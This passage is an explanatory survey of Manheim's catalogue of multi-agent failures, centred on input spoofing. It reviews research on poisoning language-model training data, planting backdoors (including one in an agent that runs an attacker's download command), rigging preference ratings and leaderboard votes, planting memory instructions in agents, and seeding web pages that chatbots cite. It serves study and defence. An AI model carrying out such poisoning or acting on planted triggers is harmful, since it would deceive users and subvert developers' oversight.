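# Input Spoofing and Filtering in Manheim's 2019 Catalogue of Multi-Agent Failures

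## What Manheim means by input spoofing and filtering

Input spoofing and filtering is a failure in which one agent corrupts what another learns, either by supplying false evidence or by keeping true evidence from reaching it. The agents may be people, companies or computer programs. David Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) names this as one of five failures that can occur when several systems that each optimise something share an environment. A trader spoofs by posting orders they intend to cancel, so that other traders' algorithms misjudge demand. A seller filters by discouraging dissatisfied customers from posting reviews.

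The paper starts from a problem with metrics, the measurable quantities that designers usually have to give machines as stand-ins for goals. For example, a website's owner who wants satisfied readers may count clicks. A metric and its goal tend to agree in ordinary conditions but diverge under strong optimisation for the metric. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant had already classified the cases that involve a single optimiser. In some, selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the metric. In others, the optimiser's model omits a factor that dominates at extremes, misses a change of regime there, or gets cause and effect wrong.

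Other agents add to these possibilities because the optimiser has to model their behaviour too. In Manheim's account, a multi-agent failure occurs when an agent that could have done well instead acts to its own detriment because of what others do, even if nobody intends harm. He uses poker to show how hard the modelling gets. In Texas Hold'em, the cards alone allow about $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ situations for two players. Each bet also carries information about a hidden hand, but a player may bet to deceive. A poker program therefore needs a model of its opponents, and any such model is approximate. Many learning systems use a very crude model that treats other agents' behaviour as noise or assumes that no adversary exists. That assumption makes spoofing possible, because the learner takes whatever it observes as a fair sample of the world.

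In the catalogue, the agent that suffers is the victim and the agent that exploits it is the opponent. The five modes are:

1. Accidental steering: several agents push a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, as when fishing fleets in separate regions together cause a collapse that none of them can see coming.
2. Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals clash, as when research groups spend on chasing grants the effort that all of them would rather put into research.
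3. Adversarial optimisation, which earlier versions call adversarial misalignment: an opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model of how the opponent can influence the system.
4. Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent fabricates or hides the evidence from which the victim learns.
5. Goal co-option: an opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on, and uses that control to change what the victim does.

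Manheim changed his account of how real these dangers were between versions of the paper. It first appeared in October 2018 as *Overoptimization Failures and Specification Gaming in Multi-agent Systems*. In that version's abstract, he wrote that such failures were poorly understood partly because they were "not yet observed in practice". In the later abstract, he describes them as "already occurring, largely unnoticed". The main incidents he cites all predate both versions: Enron's manipulation of electricity prices, a runaway price on Amazon in 2011, and allegations about high-frequency trading in a 2014 report from the US Congressional Research Service. The change therefore reflects a broader interpretation of old events. He also calls the failures seen so far "minimally disruptive".

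### The three models

Manheim defines the fourth mode in a single sentence: an opponent provides filtered evidence, or manufactures false evidence and puts it "into the training data stream of a victim agent". Three models fill this out. (Their numbers here follow the published paper; an earlier version has 4.2 and 4.3 the other way round.)

In input spoofing (Model 4.1), the victim receives public data $D(x_i \mid t)$ about the present state of the world, where the $x_i$ are events and $t$ is presumably time, though Manheim doesn't define it. The victim builds a model from these data and uses it to choose actions that return rewards $f(x \mid t)$. The opponent can generate some of the events, so the victim fits its model to a mixture of genuine and spoofed ones, and the actions that look best under the model are no longer the ones that earn the most under $f$. The spoofed events change the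 victim's estimate of how to earn the reward but leave the reward function unchanged.

Online reviews are the simplest example. Suppose ten honest customers rate a product, five giving it five stars and five giving it one, for an average of 3. If the seller adds ten false five-star reviews, the average rises to 4, and any program that recommends products by rating will recommend this one too often.

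The paper's financial example involves the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that traders have posted on an exchange. A trader who wants to sell at a higher price can post large buy orders, wait for other algorithms to treat them as demand and bid the price up, then sell and cancel the orders before anyone fills them. Manheim notes that this is illegal and that the evidence for it in high-frequency trading consisted of allegations.

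In Remark 9, Manheim connects Model 4.1 with machine learning by citing two papers on data poisoning, which means corrupting a model through its training data. Yizhen Wang and Kamalika Chaudhuri studied poisoning of online learning, in which a model updates as each new piece of data arrives. Xinyun Chen and colleagues used poisoning to plant backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, someone might add photographs to a face-recognition system's training set that show various people in one style of glasses, all labelled as the same employee. The trained system would then recognise ordinary faces correctly but admit any stranger who wore the glasses. Routine testing can miss a backdoor because performance on ordinary inputs stays more or less intact, whereas general poisoning degrades or biases a model across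 many inputs, so its owner may notice the errors.

In Model 4.2, active input spoofing, the victim now uses active learning, meaning that it chooses which data to collect next, usually the data it expects to be most informative. An opponent who can guess how the victim chooses can create a source that looks unusually valuable, so that the victim seeks it out. The paper's examples are honeypots and Sybil attacks. A honeypot is a decoy computer system set up to attract intruders and record what they do. An intruder's program that gathers data from honeypots learns about machines unlike the real ones. In a Sybil attack, one party operates many false identities, so a system that weighs evidence by the number of sources treats one party as many independent sources.

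Manheim also lists Amazon's pricing bots under Model 4.2, where they fit less well. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen described how two automated sellers, each setting its price at a fixed multiple of the other's, had driven the price of a book about flies above 23 million dollars. Prices set this way grow without limit if the product of the two multiples exceeds one. Manheim files the incident under accidental steering, since nobody planned it. For the fourth mode, he uses a suggestion from two readers of Eisen's blog that a buyer could exploit such bots to get discounts. The buyer would list the same book at a low price with no intention of selling it, wait for the bot to lower its price, and buy from the bot. This is spoofing, but Model 4.1 describes it better, because a bot that applies a fixed formula to quoted prices is not choosing what to learn from.

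In Model 4.3, input filtering, the opponent hides some true events but fabricates none, so the events the victim sees have a different distribution from those that occurred. In the review example, hiding the five one-star ratings raises the average from 3 to 5. Manheim's own example is the dark pool, a private trading venue that does not display orders to the public before a trade. Financial firms can use dark pools and other private transactions to keep their activity out of the data their competitors learn from. Manheim notes that filtering can work where an opponent is unable to fabricate data. The paper lists discouraged reviews alongside false ones as an example of Model 4.1, though by its own definitions they belong under Model 4.3.

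### Where the category ends

The paper uses the term "momentum ignition", for trades or orders meant to set off a price movement that others will follow, under both adversarial optimisation (mode 3) and input spoofing (mode 4). The published text classes it as mode 3 when a trader makes real purchases, because the victims misinterpret a real change in the market, and as mode 4 when a trader posts orders and cancels them, because this produces false evidence.

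Model 3.1 states the mode 3 side of this line more exactly:

$$G_V = x, \qquad M_V = X \sim \text{normal}(x, \sigma^2(y)), \qquad G_O = -x$$

Here $G$ is a goal and $M$ is a metric. The victim $V$ wants $x$ to be high but can observe only $X$, a noisy reading of $x$ whose variance depends on another variable, $y$. The opponent $O$ wants $x$ to be low and can observe both $X$ and $y$. The opponent selects cases where the noise is large, so the readings that attract the victim are mostly due to chance rather than to $x$. These readings are all genuine, whereas in Model 4.1 some of the victim's observations correspond to nothing real.

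Input spoofing also borders on goal co-option, Manheim's mode 5. In Model 5.3, an opponent directly alters stored labels or data inputs. Manheim's example is an attack by Han Xiao, Huang Xiao and Claudia Eckert in which flipping a limited number of training labels badly damaged a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. Machine learning researchers would call that data poisoning too, so the term covers parts of both modes. Manheim separates the modes by control. A mode 4 opponent contributes to data that the victim collects, while a mode 5 opponent has some control over the victim's own system or one it relies on. The words "relies on" make the distinction imprecise, because a company that fills its own website with false pages, knowing that a program learns from the site, fits either description.

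The definition also doesn't quite match Model 4.1, because it concerns training data while Model 4.1 concerns data about the present. A spoofed order can still make an algorithm that has finished training misread the order book and make a bad decision, but it doesn't change what the algorithm has learned. The definition and Model 4.1 are consistent if the victim keeps learning as it acts, which is the case Wang and Chaudhuri studied. Otherwise, a false order is closer to an adversarial example, an input altered at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong.

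Agents built on language models blur the line further because many of them keep a written memory. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study with Manheim among its authors, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave such agents email accounts, chat access and memory files, and let twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks. One participant with no authority over an agent got it to keep in its memory a "constitution" that outsiders could edit. The agent later shared a link to it with another agent without prompting. The planted text kept its influence from one session to the next, though nobody had retrained a model. The text also consisted of instructions rather than evidence, and Shapira and colleagues argue that a language model cannot reliably tell the two apart because it receives both as text in the same context. Since Manheim's mode 4 presupposes a victim that draws conclusions from what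 it reads, a victim that obeys what it reads is already close to mode 5.

### Is it a separate failure?

Manheim presented the catalogue on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, in *Multi Agent Overoptimization and Embedded Agent World Models*. A commenter doubted that all five modes were distinct. The commenter described adversarial misalignment as a case of the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests, and wrote that input spoofing and goal co-option then "seem like special cases of adversarial misalignment". Manheim replied that there were so many connections to existing work that tracing them might deserve another paper. He discussed literatures on cooperation in public policy, economics, law and biology, but did not address the claim about special cases.

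The commenter is right about the wording of the definitions. Mode 3 covers any opponent that exploits a victim's incomplete model of how the opponent can influence the system, and a victim's model is incomplete in this way if it does not allow for fabricated events. The published paper's contrast between real changes and false evidence does not alter this, but it does give a reason to list mode 4 separately, because the remedies differ. A victim facing Model 3.1 needs a better estimate of its own measurement error, while one facing a fabricated event needs some way to check whether the event took place. Filtering does not fit neatly into this scheme, because everything the victim sees is true, as in mode 3, but the victim needs an estimate of what is missing.

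Manheim calls the list "conceptually complete" and states three limits. The examples mostly involve two parties, which leaves out indirect manipulation and coordinated groups. The list omits factors that compound a failure, such as a crime-prediction system that sends police to an area, counts the extra crime they find there and trains on the result. It also excludes failures that do not directly involve over-optimising a metric, such as unnoticed bias in training data. Of these limits, the restriction to two parties affects mode 4 the most. It leaves out a ring of real people who agree to praise each other's products, though it covers a Sybil attack, in which one party is behind all the identities.

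Manheim does not show that his list is complete, and his three models of mode 4 are verbal sketches with a little notation and no theorems. They do not give the number of false events an opponent needs, how the damage grows with that number, or when a victim could detect the tampering. Manheim says game-theoretic versions are possible but would require more complex specifications.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a much longer taxonomy, treats Manheim's catalogue as the work most similar to it, but finds that some of its own risk factors do not fit the catalogue's focus on over-optimisation. It also cites the catalogue for the point that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict between users whose interests diverge. Neither use concerns mode 4, but the reservation about over-optimisation also applies there, because a victim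 with false beliefs can choose badly even if it optimises only weakly.

### Mitigation and predictions

The remedies Manheim discusses show the same difficulty, and none is specific to spoofing or filtering. Some limit optimisation, such as Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which ranks possible actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction instead of taking the best. If false data have corrupted the estimates, the top fraction is corrupt too, and Manheim judges such methods "not effective as a defense against exploitative agents". Isolating a system from the world would work for as long as the isolation held, but would rule out most of the system's uses. Formal guarantees of safe behaviour suit domains like driving, where the physics is well understood. Human oversight is too slow for many systems, and people can be deceived in the same ways. Giving the victim the right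 goal does not help if its beliefs are wrong. Manheim also suggests redesigning financial markets and building agents that fail gracefully when exploited. He does not discuss checking where data came from or capping the influence of any one source.

Manheim predicts that the failures will multiply as systems become more complex and more numerous, and that little short of recalling exploitable systems will stop their exploitation once they are in use. His claims about which agents will suffer most are in tension. In Remark 8, he argues that simple agents are the natural victims because agents with more accurate models of them will manipulate them. Elsewhere, he writes that many of the failures are "more problematic for agents with a higher degree of sophistication", which is why he expected no catastrophe from the rudimentary agents of 2019.

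Both claims can be true if one is about how easily an opponent succeeds and the other is about how much harm follows. An opponent can fool a pricing bot with one false listing, which costs the bot's owner the margin on a book. An agent that picks its own sources and acts on them may detect that trick, but an opponent has many more places to plant evidence and much more to gain from fooling it. Manheim does not explicitly reconcile the claims this way, and he gives neither claim a rate or threshold that an experiment could test.

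## False data in training sets and feedback

Language models learn in stages, and an opponent can supply false data at each one. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, most of it copied from the public web. Its developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of example conversations and tasks, and often trains it further on feedback, meaning people's judgements of its answers. Researchers call these later stages post-training.

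An opponent can add false data to the pretraining set just by putting it on pages that the developer's crawler will copy. Fine-tuning data often come from contractors, so the opponent would have to be one or recruit one. An ordinary user account may be enough to submit false feedback. The opponent never tampers directly with the model or the developer's computers, so all three cases fit Manheim's Model 4.1, input spoofing.

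### From a web page to a training set

Developers discard much of what they crawl, so a false statement on a web page may never reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a false comment on someone else's page would get through. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming live sites, they swapped false comments for real ones in the archived copies. They then ran those copies through the published software behind Dolma 3, an open training set. The step that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance for a page picked at random is the product:

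$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

That is 0.13%, about twice the share of Wikipedia in Dolma 3 (0.067% of documents). The estimate may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that are not visible in an archived page. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser. How outside text gets onto a page also matters. Advertisements put it on even more prominent parts of a page, but they load separately, so the archive's copies do not contain them.

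### How much false data a model needs

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an opponent controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model a backdoor, which was to produce gibberish when it saw a certain phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

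Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also hardly changed how often the backdoor worked. If the number of documents needed is constant, an opponent's task gets no harder as training sets grow, while there are more places to plant false text.

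Combining the two results, Graf and colleagues calculate that at 0.13% per page, getting 250 documents into a training set would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. This calculation understates the difficulty for the opponent, because the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, whereas the comments that passed the filters averaged 37.5 words and read like normal questions and answers. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims.

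Gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to an opponent, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to produce a command that downloads and runs a program from the opponent's server. The table gives the share of test cases in which at least one of 32 tries produced that command.

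| Trigger | 0.6B parameters | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file path containing a particular company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters in material the agent reads | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Because this measure allows 32 tries, a backdoor that fired on 8% of single tries, evenly across cases, would score about 93%. The team justifies this by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the opponent needs to succeed only once. The file path is the more worrying trigger because it can occur in a user's own request, so the opponent does not have to plant anything once the agent is in use.

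Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model, and they produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger. Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. The 4B figure for the file path was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last.

The form of the poison mattered a great deal. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the false rule in ordinary prose. The same amount of text written as mock conversations, in which an agent obeyed the rule, reached only 3.2% with the file path at 4B. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a response habit more easily than a belief. If they are right, the prose documents work as false evidence, much as Manheim described.

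Reducing the amount of poison sharply weakened the attack. With 0.0005% poison, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, the 4B model produced the command in 1.4% of cases with the rare string, where a case again counted if any of 32 tries succeeded. The comparable run at 0.1% reached 20.0%. These are single training runs and the results are noisy, as one run with 10 million tokens of poison reached only 0.8%. Even so, 500,000 tokens had little effect here, though it is slightly more than the amount that reliably made a 13B model produce gibberish. The near-constant number of poisoned documents therefore seems to apply only to simple behaviours measured before post-training.

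Neither study settles what would happen to a frontier model. 420,000 tokens would be about 0.000004% of a 10-trillion-token training set, which is about one-fortieth of the smallest share that Souly and colleagues tested. Hu and colleagues' rates rise with model size, but they tested only three sizes, and the largest is small by current standards. Many developers also train on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and that team did not test whether the backdoor survives this phase.

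Some evidence points the other way. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At 0.1% poison, preference shifted by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The poison's lack of variety may partly explain this, since it consisted of 40 short examples repeated many times, while Hu and colleagues used several hundred thousand different documents. Clean fine-tuning may also be able to correct a general preference because the preference is active during that training, whereas a triggered behaviour stays dormant.

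### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data made little difference in the gibberish experiments, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that in some cases the poison worked only when clean data was added. Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up traits that the output does not visibly express, provided both started from the same base model. The team told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German.

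A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these examples alone never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. The new copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Longer training does not explain this, because training on the poison alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Twenty times as much poison produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

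The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is a regression with two inputs, the task and the trigger:

| | Task (continuing a number list) | Trigger (the name Michael) | Trait (German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned examples | present | present | present |
| 100,000 clean examples | present | absent | absent |
| Test question from Michael | absent | present | to be predicted |

In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data don't determine which of them goes with German. Let $u$ be the part of the trait that the model links to the task, and $v$ the part it links to the trigger. Any split with $u + v$ close to 1 fits the poisoned examples. The explanation assumes that training favours small changes to the model, and that linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change than linking it to the trigger, which is a single name. The model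 therefore ends up with $u$ near 1 and $v$ near 0. A test question contains the name but no number list, so the model answers in English. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so training on them pushes $u$ towards 0, and $v$ has to rise to fit the poisoned examples.

With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples of the same task, the model minimises

$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + (a+n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2$$

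where $a$ and $c$ are the costs of attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+n_c)}$$

Clarke and colleagues chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. For 5,000 poisoned examples alone, $v = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30)$, or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples gives $1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015)$, or about 0.76. Because the constants are illustrative, it proves little that these values are close to 0% and 72%. But the formula also predicts that clean data from an unrelated task should not help, because they carry no information about $u$. This held up when the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and the German disappeared. The formula cannot explain why a second model learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

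The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. An image classifier fine-tuned on mislabelled digits with a white patch in the corner misread 9.8% of other digits that carried the patch, and 60.5% after the team added correctly labelled digits without it. In another test, the poisoned data were answers that gamed their grading, written under a prompt that asked for this. Under the same prompt, 6.7% of the resulting model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 15.7% when clean examples made up four-fifths of the training set. These results show that a victim's own clean data can complete an attack, so an opponent may not need to supply all of it. Apart from the classifier, all the results come from fine-tuning two small models, so they do not show that the effect occurs in pretraining.

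### False ratings and votes

Users may be able to spoof a model's training data just by rating its answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who prompted a 7-billion-parameter model so that it sometimes produced a chosen falsehood, and who approved the answer whenever it did. They mixed 200 such ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained the model on them. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the user's prompts had also included the question. As with documents, the number of false ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no false ratings.

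Choosing between two statements is an easy test, though. On open-ended questions, the false facts hardly appeared until the team made half of a 10,000-example training set false, and even then they appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming was an exception. After only 200 false ratings, the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of open-ended solutions, presumably because it could already produce the pattern and training only had to make it more likely. The training method also mattered. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effect on the two-way choice was only 11%, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable.

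This user is a mode 4 opponent, while someone who breaks into the developer's records and reverses honest ratings belongs in mode 5. Research on learning from preferences calls these two attacks data injection and label flipping. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that an opponent who flips labels can only reverse existing comparisons, not write new ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that misleading a model through injection may take a large set of false preferences. Hillel and colleagues needed only hundreds, but they were trying to change one claim at a time in a small model.

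The modes differ in how many votes it takes to change a ranking. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and their votes produce a public ranking. If one model leads another by 100 votes, erasing the lead would take 100 forged votes but only 50 flipped ones, because each flip takes a vote from one model and gives it to the other. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) gives the general rule that a lead of $\Delta$ votes withstands up to $\Delta - 1$ forged votes or $\lceil \Delta/2 \rceil - 1$ flipped ones.

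Leads between top models can be small relative to the total number of votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes from the site and found that a few hundred new ones could raise a model's rank. Each model appears in only about 1% of comparisons, but the ratings are linked, so a vote between two other models can also change its rank. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection, since *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a voter can identify which model wrote an answer with high accuracy. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), manipulation is feasible on rankings with around 100,000 votes, such as those for code and search, while the main text ranking, with more than 5 million, would probably require more false votes. These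 results come from simulations and do not show that anyone has rigged the site. Defences listed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) include authenticating voters, limiting how fast they can vote and detecting malicious votes.

### Screening and its limits

Developers already score training examples for quality and drop the worst. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that this removes many openly harmful examples, which tend to be badly written, but that harmful examples that look benign score about as well as ordinary data. The team then optimised harmful examples to score highly. A filter that discarded 90% of all data kept more than 90% of these, and models fine-tuned on the remaining data scored between 3.30 and 4.01 on a five-point harmfulness scale.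 Filtering this aggressively also discards most of the developer's good data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) likewise showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Comparison with verified examples can be far more precise. The method in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) flags an image as poisoned if it resembles known poisoned images more than known clean ones. Against attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in a standard dataset and discarded less than 2% of the data. The main difficulty is verifying the examples. The paper cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. Such mistakes are serious for older methods that assume every reference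 image is clean. In one, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made the detector worse than chance.

Even perfect inspection of individual examples would miss the harm in the German experiment, because each poisoned example is a harmless list of numbers. A developer who trained a test model on the whole suspicious batch would also see no German, which appears only after the batch is mixed with other data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as names or templates, before combining data, but they have not tested this.

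Other defences compare examples with one another. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) searches collections of captioned images for repeated phrases and for captions that fit poorly with those of similar images. Averaged over 19 attack set-ups, its filter removed 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones. In a collection of a million pairs with 1,000 poisoned, those rates would remove 984 poisoned pairs and about 54,000 clean ones. The filter failed against some attacks designed to evade it, and it removed data from collections with no poison.

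Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, present a method that needs no verified examples. They watch a model as it trains on the full mixture, keep the images it stays uncertain about, and train a new model on those. This works because models tend to become confident about backdoor examples unusually quickly. The method also drops clean images that are easy to learn, although Zhao and Wressnegger report little loss of accuracy.

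These three methods deal with images or captioned images, so their success rates do not apply to false rules written in ordinary prose. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider checking the model's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data. They recommend restricting an agent's permissions, running it in isolation and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These measures do not correct what the model learned from false data, but they can stop the agent from acting on it.

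## False data planted for systems that choose what they read

In active input spoofing, Manheim's Model 4.2, an opponent uses a learning system's own selection rule to lead it to bad data. The clearest tests come from active learning, where a developer has many unlabelled examples and can pay people to label only a few. The system scores each example by how unsure it is of the answer and requests labels for the highest scorers. A common score is entropy:

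$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ for example $x$. If a model that sorts photographs into cats and dogs gives a picture probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible with two classes. A second picture with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06. The system will request a label for the first picture, because a label for the second would probably change the model little. An opponent who wants a picture in the training set therefore has to make it ambiguous to the model.

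Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, tried this on three standard image datasets. A trained model received a pool of distorted images that it had misclassified. Over ten rounds it chose 10% of them for labelling and trained on the results. The opponent aimed to plant a backdoor that would make the model assign any image carrying a trigger to a target class. The opponent could alter 0.5% or 1% of the pool but could not change any labels. It started with images of the target class that already confused the model, made variants with added noise, blur or changes in brightness, put the trigger on each variant, and kept the one with the highest entropy. It repeated this up to 15 times. The labels stayed correct, so the labellers had no error to notice.

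On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the tuning raised the share of poisoned images chosen in the first round from 5.8% to 80.8%, but the backdoor remained weak. Its final attack success rate, with one try per test image, rose from 12% to 25%. About 10% of images would land in the target class by chance. A different trigger, a faint wave pattern across the whole image, reached 44%, compared with 16% when the system chose images at random. The paper's highest figure, 94%, comes from using the wave pattern on photographs of house numbers. Random selection gave 84% there, so the opponent gained only about ten points by exploiting the selection rule.

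These results also depend on the strong assumption that the opponent can see the model's parameters. When Zhi and colleagues tuned the poison on one model and used it against another, selection and attack success both fell to about the level of random choice. This happened even between models that differed only in their random starting values, because images that confuse one model do not reliably confuse another. Knowing the victim's selection rule is therefore not enough for this attack. The team suggests that a developer could combine several selection rules or choose partly at random, but did not test either defence. One result does support combining rules. Over the ten rounds, the entropy rule chose 89% of the wave-pattern images tuned to have high entropy, while a rule based on the gap between the two most likely classes chose 36%.

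### Adversarial examples

A similar search can fool a model that has finished training. The opponent takes an input $x$ with correct answer $y$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, $L$ measures its error, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change, for instance by capping the change to any one pixel. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the altered image looks the same to a person.

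Tiny changes are enough because they add up across pixels. Suppose a model's score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values between 0 and 1. The opponent raises every pixel value with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every one with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. This raises the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A 32-by-32 colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so if the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the score rises by $0.03 \times 0.01 \times 3{,}072$, or about 0.92. Real networks are more complex than a weighted sum, and opponents usually find the change $\delta$ in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the error.

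Manheim mentions such attacks under mode 3, where he calls them model evasion and notes that an opponent can prepare for them by stealing a copy of the victim's model. As in Model 4.2, the opponent searches for an input that exploits one model's weaknesses, but the consequences differ. An adversarial example does not change the victim's parameters, so the error is limited to that input, whereas a poisoned training image can affect every later decision. The same altered image can still serve both purposes. The weaker of the two triggers in the active learning experiments relies on adversarial changes to training images, and such an image belongs in mode 4 once the victim trains on it.

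Newer models that accept images and sound are also vulnerable. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 survey from Google DeepMind by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, cites a 2024 experiment in which one subtly altered image got a model to comply with a wide range of harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

### Planted web pages

Chatbots and agents that search the web also choose what they read, and an opponent can influence that choice without access to the model. The chatbot writes search queries, a search engine ranks the results, and the chatbot reads some of them. The opponent therefore needs a page that ranks well, which is easiest to achieve in a data void, a subject with few reliable sources. The page affects an answer without changing the model's parameters, so it fits Manheim's Model 4.1 better than his definition, which covers only training data.

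Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how well planting false data works in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as that all small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were painted red, and published a single web page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which gave 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source.

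Where the page was hosted mattered most. Pages on a domain more than six years old appeared in 56% of answers. Pages on new sites appeared in 29% if the team had submitted the site to Google, and in none if nobody had. Claims attached to recent news did best, and questions that presupposed a conspiracy did worst, possibly because they set off the chatbots' safeguards.

Of the 149 answers that drew on a planted page, 27% included a warning or expressed doubt. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, passed on planted content with no warning. Asking sceptically instead of neutrally reduced the share of answers that drew on a planted page only from 31% to 28%, which could be chance, but raised the share of those answers with a warning from 16% to 41%.

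Guerra and colleagues found no clear overall difference between the three chatbots, but Gemini and ChatGPT differed greatly in which sites they used. Gemini drew on pages from the old domain in 78% of answers and pages from the submitted new sites in 14%, while ChatGPT did so in 38% and 43%. An opponent who knows which chatbot people use could choose where to host false data accordingly.

All these rates are for questions that already contain the planted terms. In the team's example, someone praises an invented supplement called Ulvexa on a parents' forum and urges others to look it up. A parent who asks whether Ulvexa is safe may get the planted page, but one who asks which supplements are safe probably won't.

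### The dispute over the Pravda network

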